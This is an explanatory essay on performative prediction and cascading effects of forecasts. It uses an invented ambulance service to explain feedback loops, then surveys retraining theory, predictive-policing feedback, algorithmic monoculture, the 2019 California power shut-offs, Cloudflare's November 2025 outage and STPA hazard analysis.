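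The volunteer first-aiders are the last to join. They go on standby when the forecast is high and sit with patients until a crew arrives, so fewer callers give up. Suppose that before they joined, the underlying term was 10, k was 0.9, and the forecast had settled at 100. Their strength is only 0.2, but it raises k to 1.1, and the forecast climbs to 120, then 142, then 166, rising by more each time. The formula for the settling point now gives 10 ÷ (−0.1) = −100, but the number of calls can't be negative.

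Adding the strengths of the loops is only an approximation, because two loops can affect the same call. If the dispatchers' vehicle and the hospitals' faster handover would each keep the same caller from giving up, that call still enters the log only once, so their combined strength is below 0.9. Loops can also cancel each other out. A sepsis warning may lead doctors to give antibiotics early, which prevents some cases, and to order more blood tests, which finds others they would have missed. If those effects are −0.4 and 0.4, k is zero and the recorded rate of sepsis hardly responds to the model, even though the model is changing the treatment of many patients. A k near zero therefore rules out runaway growth but not large effects on people.

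### Swings

A self-defeating loop has a negative k. Suppose Fernhill gets a team that visits older people at home, and the service sends it out more often when the forecast is high. The visits prevent falls, so the next week's forecast is lower, the service sends the team out less often, and falls rise again.

The table starts every case at 110 and sets the underlying term so that 100 is the figure that reproduces itself.

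| k | Underlying term | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 110 | 103 | 100.9 | 100.3 | 100.1 |
| −0.8 | 180 | 110 | 92 | 106.4 | 94.9 | 104.1 |
| −1.2 | 220 | 110 | 88 | 114.4 | 82.7 | 120.7 |

At −0.8 the forecast overshoots in alternate directions, with each swing a fifth smaller than the last, while at −1.2 each swing is a fifth larger. The service then has too many visits one week and too few the next, and the cause is hard to see in any single week's figures.

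The office can stop these growing swings by publishing the midpoint between the old forecast and the new log. With k = −1.2, the forecast then goes from 110 to 99 and then to 100.1, because the effective strength becomes (1 + k) ÷ 2, or −0.1. This averaging doesn't stop the runaway loop, where the strength falls only from 1.1 to 1.05, so the forecast still climbs, but more slowly.

A negative k also hides some real growth. With k = −0.8, a lasting rise of ten calls in the underlying term adds only 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.6, calls to the log, because the prevention team prevents the rest. A budget based on the log would therefore underestimate how much work there now is.

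### Where the straight line stops

In any real service, the straight-line formula eventually stops holding. Fernhill has 150 emergencies a week, so the log can't reach the 166 calls that the formula gives for the third week. The service may run out of vehicles to send well before then, after which a higher forecast changes nothing and k is zero. Runaway loops usually end at a capacity limit like this. An auditor who arrives afterwards will find a steady forecast that matches the log and may wrongly conclude that the system was always stable.

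The rule fails in a different way for Eastgate and Millbrook, because they share one vehicle that can't be divided. For most small changes in their forecasts k is zero, but when the forecasts are nearly equal it is very large, so an average k would describe neither case.

The size of k also depends on which forecasts change. If the service divides a fixed number of vehicle hours among the 40 districts in proportion to their forecasts, raising every forecast by a tenth leaves each district's hours unchanged. A test that raised all the forecasts together would therefore detect no dispatcher loop, however strong the loop was when only one district's forecast changed.

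### From one number to a whole model

People worried about such loops long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast would change the economy and so could not be accurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), illustrates Simon's argument with a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the outcome runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. An unbroken line showing the outcome for each forecast, from the left edge to the right, must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast comes true wherever it does. In Fernhill that happens at 100. The argument doesn't show how to find this point or why it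 would be desirable.

A modern model has many parameters and makes a separate prediction for each patient or district. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term to machine learning, handles this with a distribution map, written D(θ). For any setting θ of the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that would result if the service used that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

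Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average error of model θ on the data that model θ′ brings about. Perdomo and colleagues then defined two different goals:

- A model θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′. No other model would have done better on the data that this one brought about, so retraining returns the same model.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′. Here each rival gets its own data, the data it would bring about if the service used it instead.

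A service can check stability with the data it has, by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the service can't check optimality this way, because it would need to know how every other possible model would have turned out. They also point out that the basic framework has no memory, so the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. The invented dispatchers don't fit this framework, because they rely on the forecast more over time.

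Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the error measure can have, so a high γ means that error rises steeply away from the best model. The smoothness, β, is the fastest the slope of the error can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For Fernhill, with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of k, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1, as in the tables.

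### Is regular retraining enough?

When a model's data drift, teams usually retrain it on recent records, and many do so on a schedule. This is sensible when the drift has an outside cause, such as an ageing population. If the model itself causes the drift, the theorem guarantees that repeated retraining will settle down when the feedback is weak. The guarantee fails if the feedback is too strong or, as is common, if staff act on a threshold.

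*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) considers a score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. Doctors see the score in January and respond, for instance by lowering a drug dose or treating high blood pressure. The paper uses the term "naive updating" for retraining on the resulting records as if nobody had acted. The interventions in the paper are hypothetical, and so are the following figures. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of admission, or 10% if doctors adjust their drugs, and doctors act on any score above 20%. The first score is 30%, so doctors act and 10% are admitted. The retrained model scores the group at 10%, so nobody acts and 30% are admitted. If the model is retrained every year on the previous year's records, its scores alternate between 30% and 10% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues gave an abstract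 example with the same pattern and showed that no stable model exists for it.

Even if retraining converges, the stable model can be a poor one, though it is often only slightly worse than the optimal model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts coin flips, and its predictions add to the coin's bias. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε), the same form as Fernhill's settling point, and the optimal setting is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's bias without the predictions. When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable setting is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33, but their average squared errors are close, at 0.188 and 0.183.

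But the gap can be as large as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which ε is between half the convergence limit and the full limit. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest error of all when each model is judged on the data it produces. The model is still stable, because no other model has lower error on the data this one produces.

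These examples are mathematical constructions, but Balcarcel and colleagues, most of them intensive-care doctors, describe what a bad stable model might mean on a ward. Their example involves ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, their hypothetical hospital withholds it from anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors therefore don't offer ECMO to such patients, and the patients die. When the hospital retrains the model on records from those years, the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the records can't show that these patients would benefit.

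Balcarcel and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't report a hospital where it happened. To use invented numbers, suppose a quarter of these patients survive with ECMO, none survive without it, and 36% of those in the old records had received it. Overall survival is then 0.36 × 25% = 9%. The estimate was correct for the mixture of treatments in the old records, but the doctors needed to know the chance of survival with ECMO, which was 25%.

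With these numbers, two predictions come true. If the model predicts 0%, patients get no ECMO and none survive. If it predicts 25%, they get ECMO and a quarter survive. Both predictions are stable, so retraining will keep whichever one the hospital has. Choosing the performatively optimal model would be worse, because that is always the model that predicts 0%. Its average squared error is zero, since deaths that are certain are easy to predict, while the error of the model that predicts 25% is about 0.19. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is predicting well under present conditions, from steering, which is changing conditions to make them suit the model. A hospital that judged models by error alone would reward steering here, even though every patient would die.

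So the hospital has to change what the model predicts, because retraining it more often won't solve the problem. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates each patient's outcome under a stated treatment. This requires data from patients who did and didn't get the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial. Without a trial, it also requires strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Once the hospital has stopped offering ECMO to a group, its new records contain no treated patients from that group to learn from.

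### What the 2025 and 2026 results changed

The 2020 theorem left open whether strong feedback only prevents retraining from reaching a stable model or makes one hard to find by any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) shows that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model by any method is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem computer scientists don't expect to be able to solve efficiently. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly. An approximately stable model can still be found efficiently when εβ/γ is slightly above 1, but not much beyond that.

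The result is about worst cases with many parameters. Fernhill with k = −1.2 is easy to solve, because anyone who knows the two numbers can divide 220 by 2.2 and publish 100. Weekly retraining would only move the prediction away from that figure. Still, a team whose large model keeps changing at every update shouldn't assume that a better training method will stabilize it.

Other work avoids the difficulty by letting the model choose at random between predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that this always makes it possible to find calibrated predictions efficiently, however sharply outcomes respond to them, provided the model affects outcomes but not the inputs. He also showed that calibrated predictions can be very inaccurate. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is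 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A model that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated and stable. Its average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the highest possible here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026, revised November) contains the broadest result so far. The service keeps every model its training has produced and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture becomes stable if the training method has no regret, meaning that its average error over time approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Retraining on the whole history, rather than only the latest batch, meets this condition for many common error measures. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, so it covers cases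 where staff act when a score crosses a threshold, as they often do in hospitals and schools. Most of the earlier theory excluded such cases.

It also helps when several organisations each retrain a model on data that they all affect. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier guarantee for this case that held only if the square root of the sum of the squared feedback strengths was below 1, a limit that the new proof does not have. The earlier guarantee would cover at most eleven organisations with a strength of 0.3 each.

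All this makes retraining look better than it did in 2020, at least as a way of avoiding runaway loops. But in the emergency-admission example, retraining produces a stable model that leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had never retrained it. If the hospital retrains on all past years together, the score stops jumping between 30% and 10% and hovers around 20%, the threshold. Doctors then act in about half the years, and admissions average 20%, whereas acting every year would have kept them at 10%. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge this limit and say that when stable models are also good ones is an important question for future work.

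### When the records follow the patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) developed a separate theory of selective recording in policing in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They studied systems that forecast crime in each area, send officers based on those forecasts, and add the crimes those officers discover to the data for the next forecast.

The model is an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, someone draws a ball, and the only officer goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise, it goes back alone. The proportion of each colour represents the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

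If both districts have the same crime rate, the mixture settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, and doesn't reflect the equal rates. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the system ends up sending the officer to B every day. This happens with probability 1, whatever mixture the urn starts with, as long as it has balls of each colour.

A simpler version shows why such a small difference has such a large effect. Suppose many officers are divided between A and B each month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. From an even start, discoveries split 11 to 10 in favour of B. The next month B has 11 officers for every 10 in A, and each finds a tenth more crime than an officer in A, so the ratio of discoveries becomes 121 to 100. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each month, and after 24 months B has over 90% of the officers. The urn changes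 more slowly because it keeps all its old balls, but it also ends up sending nearly all officers to B.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California. They set the starting balls from past recorded incidents and the crime rates from estimates of drug use. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, officers should have spent 56.7% of their time in the busier one, but in the urn model that share rose to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. They then simulated 300 one-year runs of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using. PredPol's forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't converge on the correct shares.

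Their correction filters the data that goes into the forecasting software without changing the software itself. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, the remaining records balance, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy.

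The mathematics of the urn is solid, but the Oakland results come from simulations in which no officers followed the forecasts and a program generated the crimes. The correction also depends on a generous assumption, that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and say their solution might not work without this assumption. Officers must also keep making some visits to every area, because if they never go to A, there are no discoveries there to keep or discard.

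In the invented ambulance service, the equivalent would be to divide each district's logged calls by the share of its emergencies that reach the log. Eastgate's 96 calls divided by 0.96 give 100, and so do Millbrook's 88 divided by 0.88. The forecasts would then be equal, and the dispatchers would have no reason to keep the vehicle in Eastgate. The planning office can't calculate those shares from its own log, which leaves out the emergencies that never reach it, so it would have to ask the hospitals.

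## Tracing effects into other services

In Fernhill, the feedback strength k measures how a forecast changes its own later values. It doesn't measure effects on other services, such as patients waiting in a hospital corridor because the forecast was low, or a town left without cover because a neighbouring service borrowed its crew. These effects may never appear in the ambulance log, so someone has to trace them through the other services.

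Unintended effects spread to other services in three main ways. Many people can act on the same prediction at once, one service can push its work onto another, or a component that several services depend on can stop working. The effect may end after one step or keep going, depending on how much spare capacity the next service has, how long the effect takes to arrive, and whether people have a substitute for what they have lost.

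### When everyone takes the same advice

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all follow a navigation system onto the same small road. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars leave. The main road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each car on it. The two roads are equally fast when 500 cars take the side road. While the side road is empty, the app predicts 20 minutes and recommends it to everyone. If all 1,000 drivers comply, the side road takes 40 minutes, twice the prediction and ten minutes longer than the main road.

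Whether the advice helps depends on how many people get it. If 400 drivers use the app and the other 600 stay on the main road, the side road takes 28 minutes and each user saves two minutes. With 600 users, it takes 32 minutes and each user loses two minutes. A trial with a few hundred drivers would therefore have found only benefits.

Delays in the traffic data make the crowding worse. If 50 cars leave each minute, the side road has its 500 cars after ten minutes. But if the app's data are ten minutes old, it will keep recommending the side road until all 1,000 cars are on it.

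Even when traffic is perfectly balanced, with 500 cars on each road, everyone takes 30 minutes, as they would without the side road. The average is lowest when only 250 cars take the side road. Those cars take 25 minutes and the rest take 30, for an average of 28.75 minutes.

Electricity prices can synchronise people in a similar way. In *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (2012), Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter modelled a grid where the operator sets a price from predicted demand and passes it on to consumers, who then adjust how much power they use. Prices become more volatile, and can eventually become unstable, as consumers respond more strongly to price relative to producers. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts too high, the operator raises the price, and consumers cut back so much that demand ends up 120 megawatts too low. The next correction overshoots by a fifth again, as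 in Fernhill when k was −1.2. Car chargers and home batteries make such strong responses easier because they can react to prices automatically.

Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2015), in *Econophysics of Adaptive Power Markets*, simulated many separate consumers instead of one average consumer. When all of them saw the same fluctuating price, a small change could make many of them draw power at once. The pricing scheme then amplified the fluctuations it was meant to smooth. Both results come from modelled markets, but they give a utility good reason to ask what share of its customers' devices will react to one signal, and how fast.

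### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two hypothetical ambulance services on either side of a county boundary each have one spare crew, which they want to place in whichever town will be busiest that night. Each service has a planner who picks the right town 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model available to both services is right 70% of the time, so either would improve its own record by switching to it. If both switch, the busiest town has no spare crew on 30% of nights, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% under the two planners. If one crew is enough, the region gains from sharing the model only if it is right more than 84% of the time.

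Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that an algorithm supplies to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They showed that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it.

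The theorem needs two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Intuitively, a firm choosing second from a shared ranking has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire, whereas a separate ranking provides an independent assessment. This loss occurs in ordinary conditions, unlike the rare crisis in which people often worry that a shared model will fail everywhere at once.

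The loss has a limit, at least in this kind of model. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest still get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. The proof considers which hires in the best arrangement an earlier firm would have taken when every firm acts selfishly. If those people account for at least half the value, the selfish firms already have that half, because they hired them. If not, the values each firm could expect from switching alone to the advice it uses in the best arrangement add up to more than half. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

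Kleinberg and colleagues call this guarantee "rather reassuring", but in an emergency service a factor of two could mean reaching half as many patients in time. The proof also assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is biased, as a forecast is when it undercounts remote districts every week, the guarantee weakens and in the worst case disappears.

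Using several suppliers' models protects a region only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies, so upgrading every model could make their mistakes more alike.

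Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a language model picked at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75 to the 20th power) expected if the firms had ranked people at random. But some of this difference reflects accuracy, not shared error. The firms all had the same job description, so 20 perfect rankings would have picked the same quarter each time and left 75% of applicants without an interview. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) gives better evidence of shared error, reporting across eleven datasets that every available model misclassified some of the same people.

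In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions. The events had already happened, but the prompts did not include the results. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect linear relationship. At that level, averaging the three forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

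However, the correlation exaggerates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no mistaken belief. Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters on a prediction website and found none. That test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

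Weather models are closer to what utilities and emergency services use. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models of different designs from the same starting conditions on 30 dates. They measured how much of the error was common to all ten models. The common part was about half of the total at one day ahead and 60% at five days, compared with the tenth or so expected if the errors had been independent. Garg and colleagues attribute this mainly to the atmosphere being hard for any model to predict in certain places, though the models' shared data may also contribute. Either way, two utilities that buy forecasts from different suppliers can both run short of power on the same cold morning.

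Sharing a forecast is a problem for services that rely on help from their neighbours, because one error can leave them all short of capacity at once. Suppose each of four hospitals is short-staffed one night in ten. If the shortages are unrelated, all four are short together one night in 10,000, and a short-staffed hospital can nearly always send patients elsewhere. If all four set their shifts by one forecast, and its errors cause the shortages, they are all short together one night in ten. The region employs as many staff as before, but on those nights none of the four hospitals has spare capacity to take another's patients.

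### How far a shifted load travels

Suppose one of these hospitals closes its emergency department for a night and its 30 patients go to the other three, ten to each. If each has room for 12 more, no other hospitals are affected. If each has room for only eight, six patients have to travel further, and the next nearest hospitals can probably take them.

Power lines behave differently, because an overloaded line disconnects to avoid damage. Suppose a line carrying 30 megawatts fails and three others take on 10 each. Each was already carrying 40 and can carry 48, so each is now two over its limit. When the first one disconnects, it passes on all 50 of its megawatts, not just the extra two, which overloads the other two lines further. Someone tracing an effect therefore needs to know both a service's limit and what the service does when it reaches that limit.

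Delay and substitutes both affect whether someone can make an emergency call during a power cut. *Modeling for Real-World Decision Support* (Kelic, 2021), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that internet phones and cordless landline phones stop working at once. Mobile phones work until their charge runs out, but they need towers, which last 8 to 18 hours on batteries or generators. Landline exchanges usually last about three days. Someone who relies on a mobile phone may be able to call for help throughout a six-hour cut but not on the second day of a longer one. A substitute helps only if it doesn't need the same thing as the service it replaces. A generator can replace the grid for a while, but it needs fuel, and fuel deliveries depend on roads and refineries.

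*Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure* (Abdelgawad and Gonzalez, 2019) simulated how a telecommunications failure would affect ten other sectors, using infrastructure managers' estimates of how much each sector depends on the others. It compared the damage from the initial failure alone with the damage when the affected sectors could also harm one another. These further effects added nothing in failures of up to six hours. In a 24-hour failure they added about 11% to the health sector's losses, and in a week-long failure they added 31%.

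The short failures had no indirect effects because the simulation gives each sector spare capacity. A sector can lose 5% of its operations before it disrupts any other sector, and none lost that much. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez say they chose the 5% arbitrarily, so an emergency planner shouldn't treat six hours as a safe limit. But the simulation shows why an exercise in which sectors report only direct effects will underestimate the effects of a long failure more than those of a short one.

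### California's power shut-offs of October 2019

On dry, windy days, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California, has to decide whether to switch off power lines. A live line can start a fire if the wind brings it down or blows a branch into it. One of the company's lines started the Camp Fire in November 2018, which killed 85 people. Switching a line off removes that danger but creates another by cutting power to everyone who depends on it. PG&E (2020) told its regulator that, from the 2019 fire season, the shut-off programme covered all its lines through areas of high fire threat, including high-voltage transmission lines.

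The company based each shut-off partly on models. Its meteorologists forecast wind and humidity in detail, then used the results to rate how readily a fire would spread in each area and how likely the wind was to damage lines. They also considered official weather warnings, the dryness of the vegetation and reports from staff in the field. A senior manager in the company's emergency centre then decided whether to cut the power. The models had a large influence on when the company considered a shut-off and which areas it considered.

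Between October 9 and 12, PG&E cut the power to 729,000 customers. A customer is an account, so many more people were affected. The company admitted giving no notice to about 23,000 of these customers, including 500 with medical conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E failed to notify 23,000 of blackouts* (2019). It had no contact details for some of them, and it overlooked others because its plan for which parts of the grid to switch off kept changing. PG&E reported cutting off about 177,000 customers in four phases from October 23 to 25. A larger round began on October 26 and reached more than 900,000 customers.

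The phone network failed much as one would expect from Kelic's figures. On October 28 the Federal Communications Commission counted 874 mobile-phone sites out of service in the affected counties, most of them for lack of power. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, more than half the sites were down. Wildfires were burning at the same time, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the blackouts complicated evacuations. An evacuation warning can't reach a mobile phone with no signal, so blackouts meant to prevent fires had weakened one of the main protections for people already near a fire.

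Water suppliers need electricity to pump water uphill. The East Bay Municipal Utility District, which serves Oakland and Berkeley, had enough warning to prepare. It brought in backup generators and asked customers to stop watering their gardens to reduce demand.

People who use oxygen machines or ventilators at home have much less time. One man who relied on oxygen died minutes after the power went off on October 9, but the coroner attributed his death to heart disease. The notification figures don't measure how many people were harmed either, because harm could also depend on whether a customer had a battery or somewhere to go.

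The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened an investigation on November 13 and wrote to the wireless companies the same day, according to its *October 2019 PSPS Events*. Utility Dive (2019) reported that it was considering sanctions over PG&E's failure to coordinate with customers, local governments and first responders. CPUC staff concluded that all the investor-owned utilities had coordinated poorly with public safety agencies and given too little thought to people with disabilities and similar needs. The commission later ordered better communication with customers who need electricity for medical reasons, according to Lake County News' *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*. In 2021 it penalised PG&E $106 million over the shut-offs.

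These harms have to be weighed against the fires that the shut-offs prevented, which nobody can count directly. After the first October event, PG&E's crews found more than a hundred places where the wind had damaged equipment or blown branches into it. Any of these might have produced a spark if the line had been live, but most sparks don't start large fires. Shut-offs also remove evidence that would help improve the models. Electrical faults don't occur on a line without power, so the fault records are missing for many of the days with the most dangerous winds.

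The closest thing to a comparison comes from Sonoma County, where PG&E switched off local lines near Geyserville on October 23 but left a transmission line running because the forecast winds were below its threshold for shutting off transmission lines. The Kincade Fire started there that night, burned about 78,000 acres and destroyed 374 buildings. State investigators later found that PG&E's transmission equipment had caused it. The fire supports the case for shut-offs, and for a wider one that night, but it is only one case, and people remember it because a fire started.

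Whether a shut-off is worth its cost depends heavily on how likely it is to prevent a disaster. Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the first October shut-off could cost up to $2.5 billion. The insurer Munich Re put the losses from the Camp Fire at $16.5 billion. By a rough calculation from those figures, such a shut-off is worth its cost if it has at least a 15% chance of preventing one fire of that size. The calculation leaves out deaths from fires and from shut-offs, and nobody knows the true probability. The commission's staff didn't try to judge whether the shut-offs were reasonable. According to RCRC, an association of California's rural counties, they said that doing so would require a far more extensive inquiry.

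Much of the harm to other services could have been avoided without accepting more fires. In July 2020 the commission required wireless companies to have 72 hours of backup power in areas of high fire threat. With this backup, PG&E could make the same decision from the same forecast, and far fewer people would lose their phone signal.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a program or a person sent it. Website owners can use the score to decide which requests to block. On November 18, 2025, a data file for this model brought down much of the network, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

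The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request it uses to make predictions. A database query produces a new file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query had always returned one set of columns, but because it didn't specify a database, it now also returned the same columns from an underlying database, which filled the file with duplicate features.

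The program that routed traffic had set aside memory for at most 200 features, which seemed generous when the model used about 60. The new file had more than 200. The program could not handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites got an error page.

The cause was hard to find because the fault came and went. The engineers were updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the query might run on an updated part and produce a bad file, or on an old part and produce a good one. The network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. (Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, below, gives the length of the outage as about two hours and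 ten minutes, but the times in the original account add up to just over three hours.)

The failure also spread to services unrelated to bot detection, including Cloudflare's login and storage products, which relied on the same routing program. Many customers couldn't log in to the control panel for their websites, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Once the file was fixed, so many people tried to log in that the control panel slowed down again for almost an hour. Outside Cloudflare, the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company.

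This was a software dependency failure. The routing program stopped because it couldn't load the model's data, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the crash. The original account mentions no new model, although Cloudflare later described the trigger as a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier, which could give the impression that engineers had released a bad one.

Some customers were still on an older version of the routing program, where traffic kept flowing but the same file caused every request to wrongly get a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. So one bad file could stop all traffic, block the wrong visitors or have no effect, depending on what the next program did with it.

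A second outage on December 5, 2025 hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). It began with a setting rather than a model's data, but Cloudflare found the same weakness behind both outages: code written as if its inputs would always be valid. The company now releases most such changes gradually, and programs that can't read a new file keep using the old one. Gradual release gives engineers time to notice a fault before it reaches everyone, but it also means the bot model gets data on new bots a little later.

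An inventory's fallback column would have revealed this risk only if it covered data a program can't read, as well as missing or wrong predictions.

### Tracing one ambulance decision with STPA

Almost everything in a region is connected to everything else, so a planner can't follow every link. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that came out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, helps the planner search in order. It treats safety as a matter of control, so the planner identifies which decisions would be dangerous in which circumstances, even if every component works. Here are the four steps from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), applied to the invented dispatchers' decision about where the spare vehicle waits.

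The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death or avoidable injury. They then name the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is an emergency in a district that no crew can reach in time. Another is patients arriving at a hospital faster than its staff can take them in.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. For the spare vehicle, it might look like this:

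| Who decides | What they control | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning office | The published forecast | Logged calls | Emergencies that never reach the log |
| Dispatchers | Where the vehicle waits | The forecast, live calls and vehicle positions | How many callers gave up, and how many staff each hospital has |
| Hospital rota managers | Staff on each shift | The forecast and their own arrivals | Where the vehicle is waiting |
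| Ambulance managers | Budgets and dispatch rules | Yearly totals | Who uses the forecast |

The last column already lists most of the problems in Millbrook. It also includes the links that a data-lineage tool would miss, because the analysts base the structure on what people do as well as on what programs exchange.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. The handbook gives four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe, and each applies to moving the vehicle:

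- The dispatcher doesn't give the instruction when it is needed, and leaves Millbrook without the vehicle while callers there are giving up.
- The dispatcher gives it when it is dangerous, and sends the vehicle to Eastgate while Millbrook's only other crew is stuck at a hospital.
- The dispatcher gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, and moves the vehicle out of Millbrook before the replacement crew arrives.
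- The dispatcher stops it too soon or continues it too long, and keeps the vehicle in Eastgate for months because of one slightly busier week.

Each entry lists the circumstances that make the action unsafe. Sending a vehicle to Eastgate is usually harmless, so a rule against it would be useless, but checking where Millbrook's other crew is before sending one might save a life.

Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios, which explain how a sensible person could take the unsafe action, or how a safe instruction could fail to have its effect. In the simplest scenario, a dispatcher keeps the vehicle in Eastgate because she mistakes logged calls for emergencies.

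Other scenarios involve services outside the dispatch room. Suppose Millbrook's hospital cuts a night shift because the forecast for Millbrook is low, and handing over a patient then takes 50 minutes instead of 20. A crew that brings in eight patients a shift spends four more hours waiting. The dispatcher orders the crew back to Millbrook, but it can't leave, so she borrows one from a third district. The cause was a staffing decision made two weeks earlier, and neither the dispatcher nor the rota manager could see the whole sequence of events.

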